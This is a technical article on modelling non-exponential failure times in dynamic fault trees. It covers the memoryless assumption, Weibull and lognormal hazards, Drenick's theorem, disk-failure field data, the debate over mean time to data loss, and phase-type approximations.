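# Non-exponential failure times in dynamic fault trees: phase-type and semi-Markov models

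## Dynamic fault trees, Markov chains and the memoryless assumption

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. The root of the tree, called the top event, represents the system failure. Each leaf, or basic event, represents the failure of one component, and the gates in between determine which combinations of failures pass upwards. US aerospace and missile programmes were using fault trees by the early 1960s, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). According to *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025), fault trees are still the standard approach in many engineering sectors, usually alongside event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first event.

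The output of an ordinary, or static, fault tree depends only on which components have failed. A dynamic fault tree adds gates whose output depends on the order of the failures, or on spares that switch on when something else breaks. Joanne Dugan and colleagues introduced dynamic fault trees in 1992. Analysts usually solve one by converting it into a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that jumps between states at rates that depend only on the current state, and giving the chain to a solver such as Storm. This method has changed little since 1992, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) still describes it.

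The conversion works because it assumes that components do not age. In the chain, a pump that has run for ten years is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. Statisticians call such a lifetime memoryless, and the exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with this property.

### The gates

An AND gate fails once all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate fails once any of them has. If components A and B fail independently, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are their probabilities of having failed by time t, an AND gate over the two has failed by time t with probability F_A(t) × F_B(t). This result depends only on the two probabilities at time t, not on the components' earlier history, so static trees can use any lifetime distribution. For dynamic trees, *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) restricts basic events to exponential distributions so that it can use Markov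 models.

The priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga) gives the example of a road trip. The travellers are stuck if their mobile phone dies and the car then breaks down, but if the car breaks down first, they phone for a tow and carry on. Once the inputs have failed in the wrong order, the gate can no longer fail.

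The spare gate has a primary component and one or more spares. Each time the active component fails, the next available spare takes over, and the gate fails when none remains. A spare may also fail while waiting. If its failure rate in use is λ, its failure rate while waiting is αλ, where the dormancy factor α is between 0 and 1. A cold spare has α = 0 and cannot fail before it is switched on, like the spare tyre in Boudali and colleagues' car example. A hot spare has α = 1 and fails at the same rate whether or not it is in use. A warm spare has α strictly between 0 and 1, although *DFTCalc*, a paper by Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues on the solver of that name, uses "warm" for α = 1. With a hot spare, switching does not affect when the components fail, so the gate is equivalent to an AND gate. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) contains a machine-checked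 proof of this.

When several spare gates share one spare, the order of failures matters even without a priority gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a vehicle management system with three computers, A, B and C, and one spare between them. If A fails, the spare replaces it, and a later failure of C makes the system fail. If C fails first and A second, the system keeps running, because its design is not symmetrical. The same two computers have failed in both cases, so a Markov chain for this system needs separate states for the two orders. It has 21 states, although four components have only 16 combinations of working and failed.

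### Survival, hazard and three lifetime distributions

Let T be the time at which a component fails. Its survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, so S(t) = 1 − F(t). Its hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failing at time t given survival up to t:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t),

where f is the probability density of T. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may be different at the next. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up (integrated) from 0 to t. Since h(t) is also minus the slope of ln S(t), it follows that

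S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

A component of age s survives a further time t with probability S(s + t) / S(s), which equals e^(−(H(s+t) − H(s))). This probability depends only on the hazard between ages s and s + t, so whether age matters depends on the shape of h.

| Lifetime | Survival S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Cumulative hazard H(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate λ | e^(−λt) | λ | λt |
| Weibull, shape k, scale η | e^(−(t/η)^k) | (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1) | (t/η)^k |
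| Lognormal, parameters μ and σ | 1 − Φ(z) | φ(z) / (σt(1 − Φ(z))) | −ln(1 − Φ(z)) |

In the last row, z = (ln t − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. A lognormal lifetime has median e^μ, and its logarithm is normally distributed.

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard. The Weibull hazard is proportional to a power of time. It falls throughout if the shape parameter k is below 1 and rises throughout if k is above 1, linearly when k = 2. At k = 1 it is constant, and the Weibull is the exponential. The lognormal hazard starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then falls back towards zero, so a component that survives past the peak becomes less prone to failure as it ages.

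NIST notes that a Weibull lifetime arises when a component fails at the first of many competing failure processes, like a chain breaking at its weakest link. A lognormal lifetime arises when damage grows in small random steps, each proportional to the existing damage, as in some kinds of corrosion and crack growth. The exponential distribution suits failures caused by external events that occur at a constant rate, such as cosmic ray hits.

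Real equipment often shows a mixture of hazard patterns. In the "bathtub curve", the hazard is high but falling in early life, flat for a long stretch, and rising at the end as parts wear out. The exponential distribution describes only the flat stretch. Not every component follows this curve, and two parts of the same machine can differ. In NASA's risk estimates for the ascent of the Space Shuttle, the main engines had a flat hazard at least until the boosters separated, while the solid rocket boosters followed something closer to a bathtub curve.

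An example in the NIST handbook is a car fuel pump whose life is Weibull with k = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours. A new pump fails within its first 4,000 hours with probability 1 − e^(−0.5^1.5), or about 30%. A pump that has already run for 4,000 hours fails within the next 4,000 with probability 1 − e^(−(1 − 0.5^1.5)), or about 48%. An exponential lifetime with the same mean, roughly 7,200 hours, would make both probabilities 43%.

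### Why only the exponential is memoryless

For an exponential lifetime, the probability of surviving a further time t from age s is

S(s + t) / S(s) = e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt) = S(t).

The age s cancels. A used component has the same distribution of remaining life as a new one, whatever its age.

To prove the converse, suppose a lifetime is memoryless, so that S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t) for all s and t, and write c for S(1). Applying this rule repeatedly gives S(2) = c², S(3) = c³ and so on. It also gives S(1/m) = c^(1/m) for any whole number m, because m steps of length 1/m make one step of length 1. Therefore S(q) = c^q for every positive fraction q. A survival function never increases, and every other time t lies between fractions arbitrarily close to it, so S(t) = c^t for all t.

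The constant c must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If c were 0, then S(1/m) would be 0 for every m, and the component would have failed at time 0. If c were 1, the component would never fail. Setting λ = −ln c gives S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential survival function.

The hazard rate gives the same result more quickly, at least for lifetimes with a density. If remaining life does not depend on age, the hazard at every age must equal the hazard at age zero. The hazard is therefore a constant λ, and S(t) = e^(−H(t)) becomes e^(−λt).

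### The Markov chain of a priority-AND gate

To turn a fault tree into a Markov chain, Stamatelatos and colleagues start from the state in which everything works. They fail each active component in turn, check each new state against the tree to see whether the system is still up, and repeat from every state in which it is. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components.

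For a priority-AND gate with inputs A and B, in that order, four states are enough. Let A fail at constant rate a and B at constant rate b. From state 0, in which both work, a failure of A leads to state 1 and a failure of B leads to state 3, where the gate is safe. From state 1 the only way out is a failure of B, which leads to state 2, where the gate has failed. States 2 and 3 have no exits. Writing p₀ to p₃ for the probabilities of being in each state at time t, and a dash for the rate of change, we get:

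| State | Situation | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B both work | p₀′ = −(a + b)p₀ | e^(−(a+b)t) |
| 1 | A has failed, B works | p₁′ = a p₀ − b p₁ | e^(−bt) − e^(−(a+b)t) |
| 2 | A failed, then B: gate failed | p₂′ = b p₁ | 1 − e^(−bt) − (b/(a+b))(1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) |
| 3 | B failed first: gate safe | p₃′ = b p₀ | (b/(a+b))(1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) |

The chain starts in state 0, so p₀(0) = 1, and by the first equation p₀ decays exponentially. Substituting p₀ into the second equation and multiplying through by e^(bt) gives (p₁e^(bt))′ = a e^(−at). Integrating from zero gives p₁ = e^(−bt)(1 − e^(−at)), which is, as expected, the probability that B is working times the probability that A has failed. Integrating b p₁ and b p₀ gives the other two solutions, and the four add up to 1.

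Suppose a priority AND gate fails only if both inputs fail, A before B, and that their failure times are exponential with means of 1,000 hours for A and 4,000 for B. The probability that the gate has failed by 1,000 hours is 7.9%, compared with 14.0% for a plain AND gate. The probability that it eventually fails is a/(a + b), where a and b are the failure rates of A and B, which gives 80% here. If B had to fail first, it would be 20%.

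State 1 has a counterpart in NASA's example of a standby system with a primary unit, a cold spare and a switch. If the switch fails while the primary is running, the system keeps working but can no longer switch to the spare, so it fails when the primary fails. The probability of being in this state at time t is e^(−λp t) − e^(−(λp+λs)t), where λp and λs are the failure rates of the primary and the switch. This is the same expression as p₁.

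### The step that drops the age

The model loses the age of the surviving component when it jumps from state 0 to state 1. Suppose A fails at time s. B has then been running for s hours, and its true probability of lasting a further u hours is S_B(s + u) / S_B(s). State 1 doesn't include s. It records only that A has failed and B works, and its single exit has rate b, so the model gives B a probability of e^(−bu) of lasting a further u hours.

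For an exponential B, the two expressions are equal by the cancellation above, so leaving s out of the chain does not change the result. Arnold and colleagues justify the same step in their solver by noting that when two exponential transitions compete and one fires, the remaining delay of the other is still exponential with its old rate.

For any other lifetime the ratio does depend on s, at least for some ages, and no single rate out of state 1 can be right for all the times at which the chain might arrive there. The exact probability that the gate has failed by time t is the integral, over s from 0 to t, of

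f_A(s) × (S_B(s) − S_B(t)).

In words, A fails at s, and B is alive at s but dead by t. An analyst who keeps the four states and gives B a fresh Weibull lifetime on entry to state 1 computes something else, namely the integral of

f_A(s) × S_B(s) × (1 − S_B(t − s)).

Here the calculation treats B as new when A fails. With two of the fuel pumps as inputs and t = 8,000 hours, it gives about 14.3%, whereas the exact answer is 20.0%. It underestimates the risk because the pumps wear out, so treating B as new lowers its hazard. For a component whose hazard falls with age, it would overestimate the risk.

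### Three places where age matters

The simplest case is components that age side by side, as in the priority-AND gate. *Reliability Indices*, by Frattini, Bovenzi and colleagues, studies another example, two parallel processors with rising Weibull hazards. When one fails, the survivor's hazard depends on its total running time, including the time before that failure. Without repairs, each processor is exactly as old as the system, so system time gives the age of both. The analyst can therefore replace the constant rates with hazards that vary with system time, h_A(t) and h_B(t), and the equations for the gate remain exact, though they are harder to solve.

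A spare breaks this arrangement, because its age in use is less than the age of the system. A cold spare that takes over at time s is new at time s. A warm spare is somewhere in between, and the modeller must decide whether waiting only lowers its risk of failure temporarily or also uses up some of its life. This decision is unnecessary in the exponential case. Arnold and colleagues assume that ageing in the dormant state carries over when the spare switches on. One way to model this is to let the spare age at α times the normal rate while it waits. A fuel pump with α = 0.5 that has waited 4,000 hours then enters service with an effective age of 2,000 hours, and fails within its next 4,000 hours with probability 41%, compared with 30% for a cold spare and 48% for a hot one. A chain with constant rates would give the same probability for all three.

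A constant repair rate makes repairs memoryless as well. A repair that has been under way for ten hours has the same expected remaining time as one that has just begun. If a second component fails during the repair, the chain moves to a new state that does not record the hours already spent. For this reason, Tolo and Andrews allow a Markov model in place of a Petri net, a more flexible kind of model, only when both failure and repair times are exponential.

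The mean time to system failure can also depend on whether repair resets a component's age. In Frattini and colleagues' system, where one processor failure in ten immediately takes the whole system down, the mean is 1.81 years if a repaired processor keeps its old age and 4.62 years, by simulation, if it returns as good as new. In the as-good-as-new case, the two processors generally have different ages, and the system's age no longer determines both. Neither does the time since the last jump, which is the only time tracked by a semi-Markov process (a chain whose time in each state may follow any distribution). Frattini and colleagues handle this case by building each Weibull lifetime out of exponential phases.

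## The case for keeping exponential failure times

Engineers know that many components age, yet they often give them exponential lifetimes. They do this partly for convenience, since an exponential lifetime has only one parameter and suits a Markov chain. But mathematical results also show that in some cases the shape of a component's lifetime distribution hardly affects the answer, and there are practical arguments based on how people run equipment and record its failures.

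### Many parts, replaced as they fail

A machine with many parts in series stops whenever any part fails. If a technician replaces each failed part with a new one and restarts the machine, the parts will have a wide mixture of ages after many years. Any single part may fail at fairly regular intervals, but the failures of all the parts together approach a Poisson process, in which the times between events are independent and exponential.

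Telephone engineers came across this result before reliability engineers did. An exchange receives calls from thousands of subscribers, each of whom rings rarely and in their own pattern. Palm proved in 1943 that the combined stream of calls is close to a Poisson process, and Khintchine later gave a more rigorous proof of what is now the Palm–Khintchine theorem. Drenick proved a version for complex equipment in 1960. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick’s failure law of complex equipment*, review these proofs. Drenick's version has the following conditions:

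- The parts are independent and in series.
- A new part of the same type replaces each failed part, in negligible time.
- The machine has run long enough to reach equilibrium, so that the mixture of ages no longer depends on when it started.
- As the number of parts grows, each part's share of the failures becomes negligible.
- Very early failures are rare enough. Near t = 0, each part's F(t) must shrink at least as fast as some positive power of t. All the usual lifetime distributions meet this condition.

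A short calculation shows why the shape drops out. Suppose there are n identical parts with mean life M. In equilibrium, the probability that a given part fails within the next t hours is 1/M times the integral of S(x) from 0 to t. If t is short compared with M, then S(x) is close to 1 throughout the integral, and the probability is about t/M for any lifetime distribution. The machine runs for t hours without a failure if all n parts survive, which has probability

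(1 − t/M)^n ≈ e^(−nt/M).

This is an exponential survival function with rate n/M, the sum of the parts' average failure rates.

The approximation can be good even when n is modest. Ten of the fuel pumps from the earlier example (Weibull, k = 1.5, mean life about 7,200 hours), in series and in equilibrium, have a 35% probability of running for 722 hours, the mean time between failures, without a failure. For an exponential, the probability is 37%. In simulations by Collins and Huzurbazar, ten components with gamma lifetimes were enough to bring the system close to an exponential, but a mixture of Weibull, gamma and lognormal components needed more.

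The result fails for new equipment. The probability that ten new pumps all run for 722 hours is 76%, about twice the exponential figure, because none has begun to wear out. Adding pumps widens the gap. The time to the first failure among n identical new Weibull parts has survival function e^(−n(t/η)^k), which is Weibull with the same k, however large n is. With 1,000 new pumps, the probability of a failure in the first 7.2 hours is 2.7%, whereas the exponential approximation gives 63%.

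As early as 1953, *Failure of Complex Equipment* treated equipment with all-new components separately from equipment that had run for a long time with replacements. According to *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems*, much equipment does not last long enough to reach the steady state. *New Approximations for the Event Count Distribution for Superimposed Renewal Processes* points out that the Poisson approximation is inaccurate for a small or moderate number of new components. *Series Systems and Reliability Demonstration Tests* shows that times between failures in a partly aged system can look exponential while their rate is still changing. A buyer who tests such a system to estimate its mean life when fully aged may therefore accept equipment that is much too unreliable.

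A small redundant system on its first mission meets hardly any of Drenick's conditions. Suppose an aircraft has two new pumps and needs only one. Each pump accounts for half of the failures, so neither share is negligible. Nobody replaces the first pump to fail before the second one fails, and the pumps are not in series. Of the conditions on the system as a whole, only independence still holds, and a shared fuel supply could violate that too.

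The theorem is more useful for choosing the basic events of a fault tree. An exponential lifetime is reasonable for a basic event that represents a large, old assembly of parts in series, even if every part wears out, but the theorem does not support an exponential for a single pump.

### Long-run availability

Some quantities do not depend on the shape of the lifetime at all. Suppose a component alternates between working periods with mean length U and repairs with mean length R, and each cycle is independent of the others. After N cycles, for large N, it has worked for about N × U hours out of a total of about N × (U + R), by the law of large numbers. Its long-run availability, the fraction of time for which it works, is therefore

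A = U / (U + R).

The derivation uses only the two means. The probability that the component is working at time *t* tends to the same value as *t* grows, unless every cycle length is a multiple of some fixed period. *A General Reliability Model for Data Storage Systems* (Venkatesan and Iliadis, 2012) uses this standard result for storage nodes.

For independent components, the result extends to static gates. An AND gate's long-run unavailability is the product of its inputs' unavailabilities. Ross, in *Multicomponent Reliability Systems*, goes further and studies the average failure rate, uptime and downtime of whole systems whose components alternate independently between working and repair. With two components in parallel, the system goes down when A fails during a repair of B, or B during a repair of A. The long-run number of system failures per hour is therefore

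(1 − A_B)/(U_A + R_A) + (1 − A_A)/(U_B + R_B),

which again depends only on the means. A plant manager who wants to know the average downtime over decades loses nothing by using exponential distributions here. Independence is essential, though. Two machines that wait for the same repair crew are not independent, and neither are a primary unit and its cold spare.

Pumps with the same availability can have very different risks of early failure. If a pump has a mean life of 7,222 hours and repairs take 24 hours on average, its availability is 99.7%. The probability that a new pump fails in its first 1,000 hours is 4% if its Weibull shape parameter is 1.5, 13% if its lifetime is exponential, and 41% if its shape parameter is 0.5. The first failure is what matters for a spacecraft or a missile, because it gets no repairs.

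Availability also leaves out the order of failures. Suppose A and B each take ten hours to repair on average, and both are down. If both repair times are exponential, A failed first in half of such cases. If A's repairs always take exactly ten hours and B's are exponential, A failed first in only 37% of them, because only B's outages can last longer than ten hours. A and B have the same availabilities under both assumptions, but a priority-AND gate would give different results.

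### The flat part of the bathtub curve

A component's hazard could be constant in service even though it varies over the component's whole life. Manufacturers can run new units for a while before delivery, so that the weak ones fail in the factory, and operators can retire units before they wear out. The units are then in service only during the flat middle of the bathtub curve. Collins and Huzurbazar note that many engineers make it a design goal to keep this flat part as long as possible.

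To use this argument, an analyst needs to know when the flat part begins and ends, which requires data on failures by age. Some components may have no flat part. A crack in a pipe grows from the day it forms, and replacing the pipe at 20 years does not make its hazard constant before then.

### Too little data to fit a shape

Analysts often know only how many components failed and their total operating hours, which give only a mean lifetime. Among all lifetime distributions with a given mean, the exponential has the greatest entropy, so in that sense it adds the fewest assumptions. MIL-HDBK-217F, a US military handbook for electronic equipment, takes roughly this approach by giving each component a constant failure rate and adding up the rates.

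Even when analysts have the individual failure times, they need a fair number of them to estimate the Weibull shape k precisely. If r components have all run to failure, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.78k/√r. With ten failures and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 2.4, which includes both a constant hazard (k = 1) and one that rises faster than linearly (k > 2). With a hundred failures, the range narrows to about 1.3 to 1.7. Failing to reject the exponential on ten failures is therefore weak evidence for it.

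Sparse data and the theorem on pooled failures are both relevant to Collins and Huzurbazar's model of nuclear plant piping. A plant may have more than 40 miles of piping, with thousands of elements in series. Fleming's earlier Markov model follows a single element through stages of damage to a catastrophic failure, with repairs after inspections. The reactor logs behind it were good enough to estimate only mean times. But constant rates conflict with what engineers know about processes such as stress corrosion cracking, so Collins and Huzurbazar replaced the exponential times with lognormal, Weibull and inverse Gaussian ones, using Fleming's rates and taking the spread of each distribution from published studies. When they simulated 1,000 such elements in series, the system's failure times looked roughly exponential.

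Not knowing the shape of the failure-time distributions did little harm here because the plant has so many elements that their differences average out. That averaging does not happen in a fault tree with four components. The maximum-entropy argument does not help either, since it describes what the analyst knows, not how the component fails. An analyst who knows that a bearing wears out knows more than its mean life, and can try a range of plausible shapes to see how much the result changes.

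### Failure rates in the field

Computer disks provide some of the best evidence on real failure rates, because data centres own so many of them. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, analysed replacement records for about 100,000 disks from at least four manufacturers, over periods of up to five years. On average, about 3% of disks were replaced each year, whereas the manufacturers' data sheets implied that at most 0.88% would fail. The gap is partly due to customers replacing disks that manufacturers consider healthy. One manufacturer found nothing wrong with 43% of returned disks.

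The replacement rates also changed with age. In a cluster of 765 computers with 3,406 disks, the rate nearly doubled from the first year to the second, or from the second to the third. In years four and five, the rate was seven to ten times what the data sheets implied. Schroeder and Gibson found little sign of high early failure rates, and no period of constant rates after the first year.

In *Reliability Model and Assessment of Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)*, Elerath (2007) analysed nearly half a million disks of ten products from four manufacturers and rarely found a constant failure rate. Failure rates differed even between disks of the same model made at different times. For one model, Elerath fitted a separate Weibull distribution to the disks made in each of three months. Disks from one month had a nearly constant hazard, and those from the other two had a hazard that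 rose from the start. The share of disks that would fail in their first year ranged from 1.4% to over 4%.

| Source | Quantity fitted | Sample | Weibull shape k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elerath | Disk lifetimes, three monthly batches | About 51,000 disks; 309, 624 and 902 failures | 0.98, 1.30, 1.36 |
| Elerath | Disk lifetimes, three further batches | About 59,000 disks; 198, 992 and 921 failures | 1.10, 1.22, 1.49 |
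| Schroeder and Gibson | Time between disk replacements in one cluster | 3,406 disks over five years | 0.71 |

Some of Elerath's populations did not fit a Weibull distribution. In one, the hazard rose and later fell. The manufacturer traced this to contamination. Some disks left the factory with many particles inside and wore out early, leaving the cleaner disks behind. A mixture like this can have a falling hazard even if every disk in it has a constant one, because the worst disks fail first.

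Unlike the other two rows, the last row of the table describes the gaps between successive replacements anywhere in the cluster, not the lives of individual disks, so a shape below 1 is compatible with disks that wear out. The expected wait for the next replacement was about four days just after a replacement, but ten days if ten days had already passed without one. Schroeder and Gibson rejected an exponential distribution for these gaps, even within single years or six-month periods. The squared coefficient of variation was 2.4, compared with 1 for an exponential.

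This result is surprising because the Palm–Khintchine theorem should apply well to thousands of disks in one cluster. The likely explanation is that the cluster violated two of the theorem's conditions. The disks were ageing together, so the process was not in equilibrium, and they were probably not independent, since they shared a machine room and its temperature. The numbers of replacements in consecutive weeks had a correlation of 0.72. Two disks failed within the same hour four times as often as the exponential distribution predicted. For a redundant system, this clustering may matter more than the shape of each disk's lifetime distribution, and giving every disk its own Weibull distribution would not capture it.

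An earlier study by Schroeder and Gibson covered all kinds of computer outages, from hardware and software faults to operator mistakes, on more than 20 clusters over nine years. The time between failures again fitted a Weibull distribution with a falling hazard. Most other studies of computer failures also found falling hazards, but one found a flat hazard and another a rising one.

### The dispute over disk arrays

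A redundant disk array can rebuild the contents of a failed disk from the other disks. The simplest designs lose data if a second disk fails before the rebuild finishes. The standard Markov model has three states: all n disks work, one has failed, or data are lost. If disks have mean life M and rebuilds have mean length R, both exponential, the mean time to data loss (MTTDL) is

MTTDL = (M²/R + (2n − 1)M) / (n(n − 1)) ≈ M² / (n(n − 1)R).

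In an example from Elerath, an array has eight disks, each with a mean life of 461,386 hours, and a rebuild takes 12 hours. The formula for mean time to data loss (MTTDL) gives 36,162 years. An owner of 1,000 such arrays would expect 0.28 data losses in ten years.

In *Mean time to meaningless*, Greenan, Plank and Wylie argue that storage engineers should abandon both the MTTDL and the Markov models behind it. One of their objections is that an MTTDL of 1,400 years is an average over an infinite period, while a designer wants to know the chance of losing data in the first ten years. They propose reporting the expected number of bytes lost per terabyte over a stated period instead. Their objection to the mean would hold even if every disk had an exponential lifetime. For five disk-array designs, Amer compared reliability estimates based on the MTTDL with those from solving the Markov model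 directly. The MTTDL generally gave good estimates of long-term reliability, except for arrays without repair, but it made short-term reliability look significantly worse than it was.

They also object that the chain does not track the disks' ages or a rebuild's progress. Both matter because disks wear out and a rebuild has a minimum duration, set by the amount of data to copy, and usually a maximum. If an array can tolerate two failures and the first disk is 90% rebuilt when the second fails, only the last 10% of the first disk is still exposed to errors on the others. A model without this information overestimates the risk of losing data.

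Elerath's simulations suggest a much larger error in the opposite direction. Over ten years, they produced up to 5,000 times as many double-disk failures as the MTTDL formula gives. However, this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an exponential with a Weibull, because Elerath's model also includes latent defects (corrupted data that nobody notices until a rebuild needs them), which the formula omits. A Markov model could include latent defects too.

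Venkatesan and Iliadis defend the formula by deriving it without assuming exponential lifetimes. In the long run, n disks with mean life M produce n/M failures per hour. After each failure, the other n − 1 disks vary in age, so the calculation used earlier for parts in series applies. Each disk fails during a short rebuild with probability about R/M, whatever its lifetime distribution. The probability of data loss after a first failure is then about (n − 1)R/M, and the mean time to data loss is M²/(n(n − 1)R), as before.

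The derivation needs rebuilds to be much shorter than disk lives. It also needs new disks to be unlikely to fail during a rebuild. In symbols,

(1/R) × ∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt ≪ 1,

where G is the distribution function of the rebuild time and the integral runs from zero to infinity. If every rebuild takes exactly R hours, the left side is at most F(R), the probability that a new disk fails within one rebuild. Weibull lifetimes with k of at least 1 meet this condition when R is much smaller than M. Those with k below 1 may not, because many of their failures happen at the very start.

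Venkatesan and Iliadis checked the result by simulating systems of 4 to 50 storage nodes, with Weibull shapes of 0.7, 1 and 1.2. The formula's predictions typically fell within the simulations' 95% confidence intervals, but deviated slightly for a shape of 0.7 when there were many nodes. The distribution of rebuild times made no difference with two copies of the data, but with three, exponential rebuild times gave half the MTTDL of fixed rebuild times with the same mean. This is because a second failure is more likely to occur during a long rebuild than a short one, and it then leaves more data exposed to a third failure.

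These results concern the mean time to data loss, not the chance of losing data early. Venkatesan and Iliadis say that losses within about 1,000 days were much more likely with a Weibull shape of 1.2 than with exponential lifetimes. But they ran each simulation only 100 times. With an exponential time to data loss and their mean of 29,314 days, only about three or four of the 100 runs would end that early, so the difference could easily be chance.

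The more serious limitation is that the derivation ignores the period before the disks reach a settled mixture of ages. In the simulations, nodes lasted 1,000 or 10,000 hours on average, and the systems usually ran through many generations of them. Real arrays may not last for that many generations of disks. The worst of Elerath's first three batches had k = 1.36 and, if the fitted curve holds at later ages, a mean life of almost nine years. The hazard of such a disk stays below its long-run average for the first five years. For an array of new disks, the MTTDL formula would overstate the risk of data loss in the first year more than fivefold. Fast repair makes the shape unimportant if operators keep an array running for decades by replacing disks, but not if they fill it with new disks and scrap it after five years.

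In a later rebuttal to an article on RAID-6 arrays, which can survive two disk failures, Iliadis and a co-author argue that the MTTDL is still a useful metric. Greenan and colleagues recommend simulation, which can track the age of every disk and the progress of every rebuild. Gopinath (2015) rejects the stronger claim that only simulation can be accurate, and uses approximations in a more detailed model to handle Weibull lifetimes and partly finished repairs.

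## Building Weibull and lognormal lifetimes from exponential phases

A Markov chain does not track a component's age directly, but it can represent age roughly by using several states for a working component. Suppose a pump passes through a few hidden stages before it fails and leaves each one at a constant rate. The time spent in each stage is memoryless, but the pump's whole lifetime is not, because an old pump is more likely than a new one to have reached the last stage.

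Statisticians call these stages phases. The time a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state (one with no exit) has a phase-type distribution. In Fleming's model of nuclear piping, the phases are physical stages of damage, but Asmussen, Nerman and Olsson (1996), in *Fitting Phase-Type Distributions via the EM Algorithm*, point out that in many uses they are purely descriptive.

### Definition and formulas

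A starting row vector p and an n × n rate matrix Q define a phase-type lifetime with n phases. The entry p_i is the probability that a new component starts in phase i. Each off-diagonal entry Q_ij is the rate of jumping from phase i to phase j, and each diagonal entry Q_ii is minus the total rate of leaving phase i, including by failure. The column of failure rates from each phase is r = −Q**1**, where **1** is a column of ones.

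The formulas look like those for an exponential lifetime, with the matrix Q in place of −λ:

- Survival: S(t) = p e^(Qt) **1**
- Density: f(t) = p e^(Qt) r
- Moments: E(T^j) = j! p (−Q)^(−j) **1**

The matrix exponential e^(Qt) is the sum I + Qt + (Qt)²/2! + (Qt)³/3! + …, and its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a component starting in phase i is in phase j at time t. With a single phase, Q is −λ, and the formulas reduce to those of the exponential distribution.

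Take a component that starts in phase 1, moves to phase 2 at rate 2 per year, and fails from phase 2 at rate 1 per year. Then p = (1, 0), the rows of Q are (−2, 2) and (0, −1), and r has entries 0 and 1. The component is still in phase 1 at time t with probability e^(−2t). The probability of phase 2 satisfies the same kind of equation as state 1 of the priority-AND gate, and the solution is 2(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). Adding the two gives

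S(t) = 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t).

The density is the probability of phase 2 times the failure rate of 1, so the hazard is

h(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t)) / (2 − e^(−t)).

It starts at zero, reaches 0.77 per year after one year and approaches 1. The component ages, although each of its phases is memoryless.

The moments come from the inverse of −Q, which has rows (½, 1) and (0, 1). Its entries are the expected years in each phase, so the first row adds up to a mean life of 1.5 years. The square of this inverse has first row (¼, 1½), so the second moment is 2 × (¼ + 1½) = 3.5. The variance is 3.5 − 1.5² = 1.25, and the squared coefficient of variation is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56.

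### Common arrangements of phases

Most applications use one of a few simple arrangements. In the table, an arrow is a jump at a constant rate.

| Form | Route to failure | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Erlang | 1 → 2 → … → n → failed, with the same rate on every arrow | exactly 1/n |
| Hypoexponential | 1 → 2 → … → n → failed, with any rates | from 1/n to just under 1 (n > 1) |
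| Hyperexponential | Start in phase i with probability p_i, then i → failed | 1 or more |
| Coxian | 1 → 2 → … → n → failed, with a possible exit i → failed from every phase | 1/n or more |
| Acyclic | Any route that never returns to a phase | 1/n or more |

The acyclic form is no more general than the Coxian. Cumani, and separately Dehon and Latouche, proved in 1982 that every acyclic phase-type distribution has a Coxian version with the same number of phases, ordered from fastest to slowest. Fitting an acyclic distribution with n phases therefore requires estimating only 2n − 1 parameters.

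Allowing loops among the phases rarely improves the fit much. In most of their experiments, Asmussen and colleagues found that a Coxian distribution, which has no loops, fitted almost as well as a general phase-type distribution with the same number of phases. The clearest exception was an artificial lifetime they built from 15 phases in a row, with an exit from the first and a jump from the last back to the first. Its density has waves, which the general form reproduced much better than the Coxian.

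### Any lifetime, given enough phases

Phase-type distributions can approximate any positive lifetime distribution F as closely as one likes. One construction divides time into short slots of length 1/m. The component passes through j phases, each at rate m, with probability F(j/m) − F((j − 1)/m), the true probability of failing in slot j. The total time through those phases has mean j/m, the end of the slot. For a slot near time t, its standard deviation is about √(t/m), which shrinks to zero as m grows. All these routes can share one long row of phases, with the starting vector setting the probability that j phases remain at the start.

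This construction needs many phases. For the fuel pump from the earlier examples (Weibull, k = 1.5, η = 8,000 hours), covering 99.9% of lifetimes with 100-hour slots takes about 290 phases. Even then, a lifetime of 10,000 hours is represented by a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 hours. Better fitting methods need far fewer phases, but the theorem doesn't give the number required.

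Abrupt changes in the hazard are hard to fit with any method. Asmussen and colleagues fitted the lengths of 107 eruptions of a geyser in Yellowstone National Park, none of which was shorter than 1.67 minutes. The hazard is zero up to that point and then climbs steeply. They tried 15 phases in a general arrangement and 30 in a Coxian one, and concluded that rapid changes in the hazard need very many phases, especially if they come late. Ten phases also gave a poor fit to a lifetime uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

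For a continuous lifetime, the theorem guarantees a small absolute error in F(t). If the true probability of failure during a short mission is one in a million, an absolute error of 0.001 is a thousand times that probability, which makes the approximation useless in practice.

### The smallest number of phases

Aldous and Shepp proved that a phase-type lifetime with n phases has a squared coefficient of variation of at least 1/n, and that only the Erlang distribution reaches this minimum. Weng, Yu and Zhu (2026) outline the proof in *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta methods*. Let m_i be the mean remaining life from phase i. The time already survived plus m_i starts at the mean lifetime, ends at the actual lifetime, and never drifts up or down on average. The variance of the lifetime is therefore the expected sum of the squared jumps in m_i.

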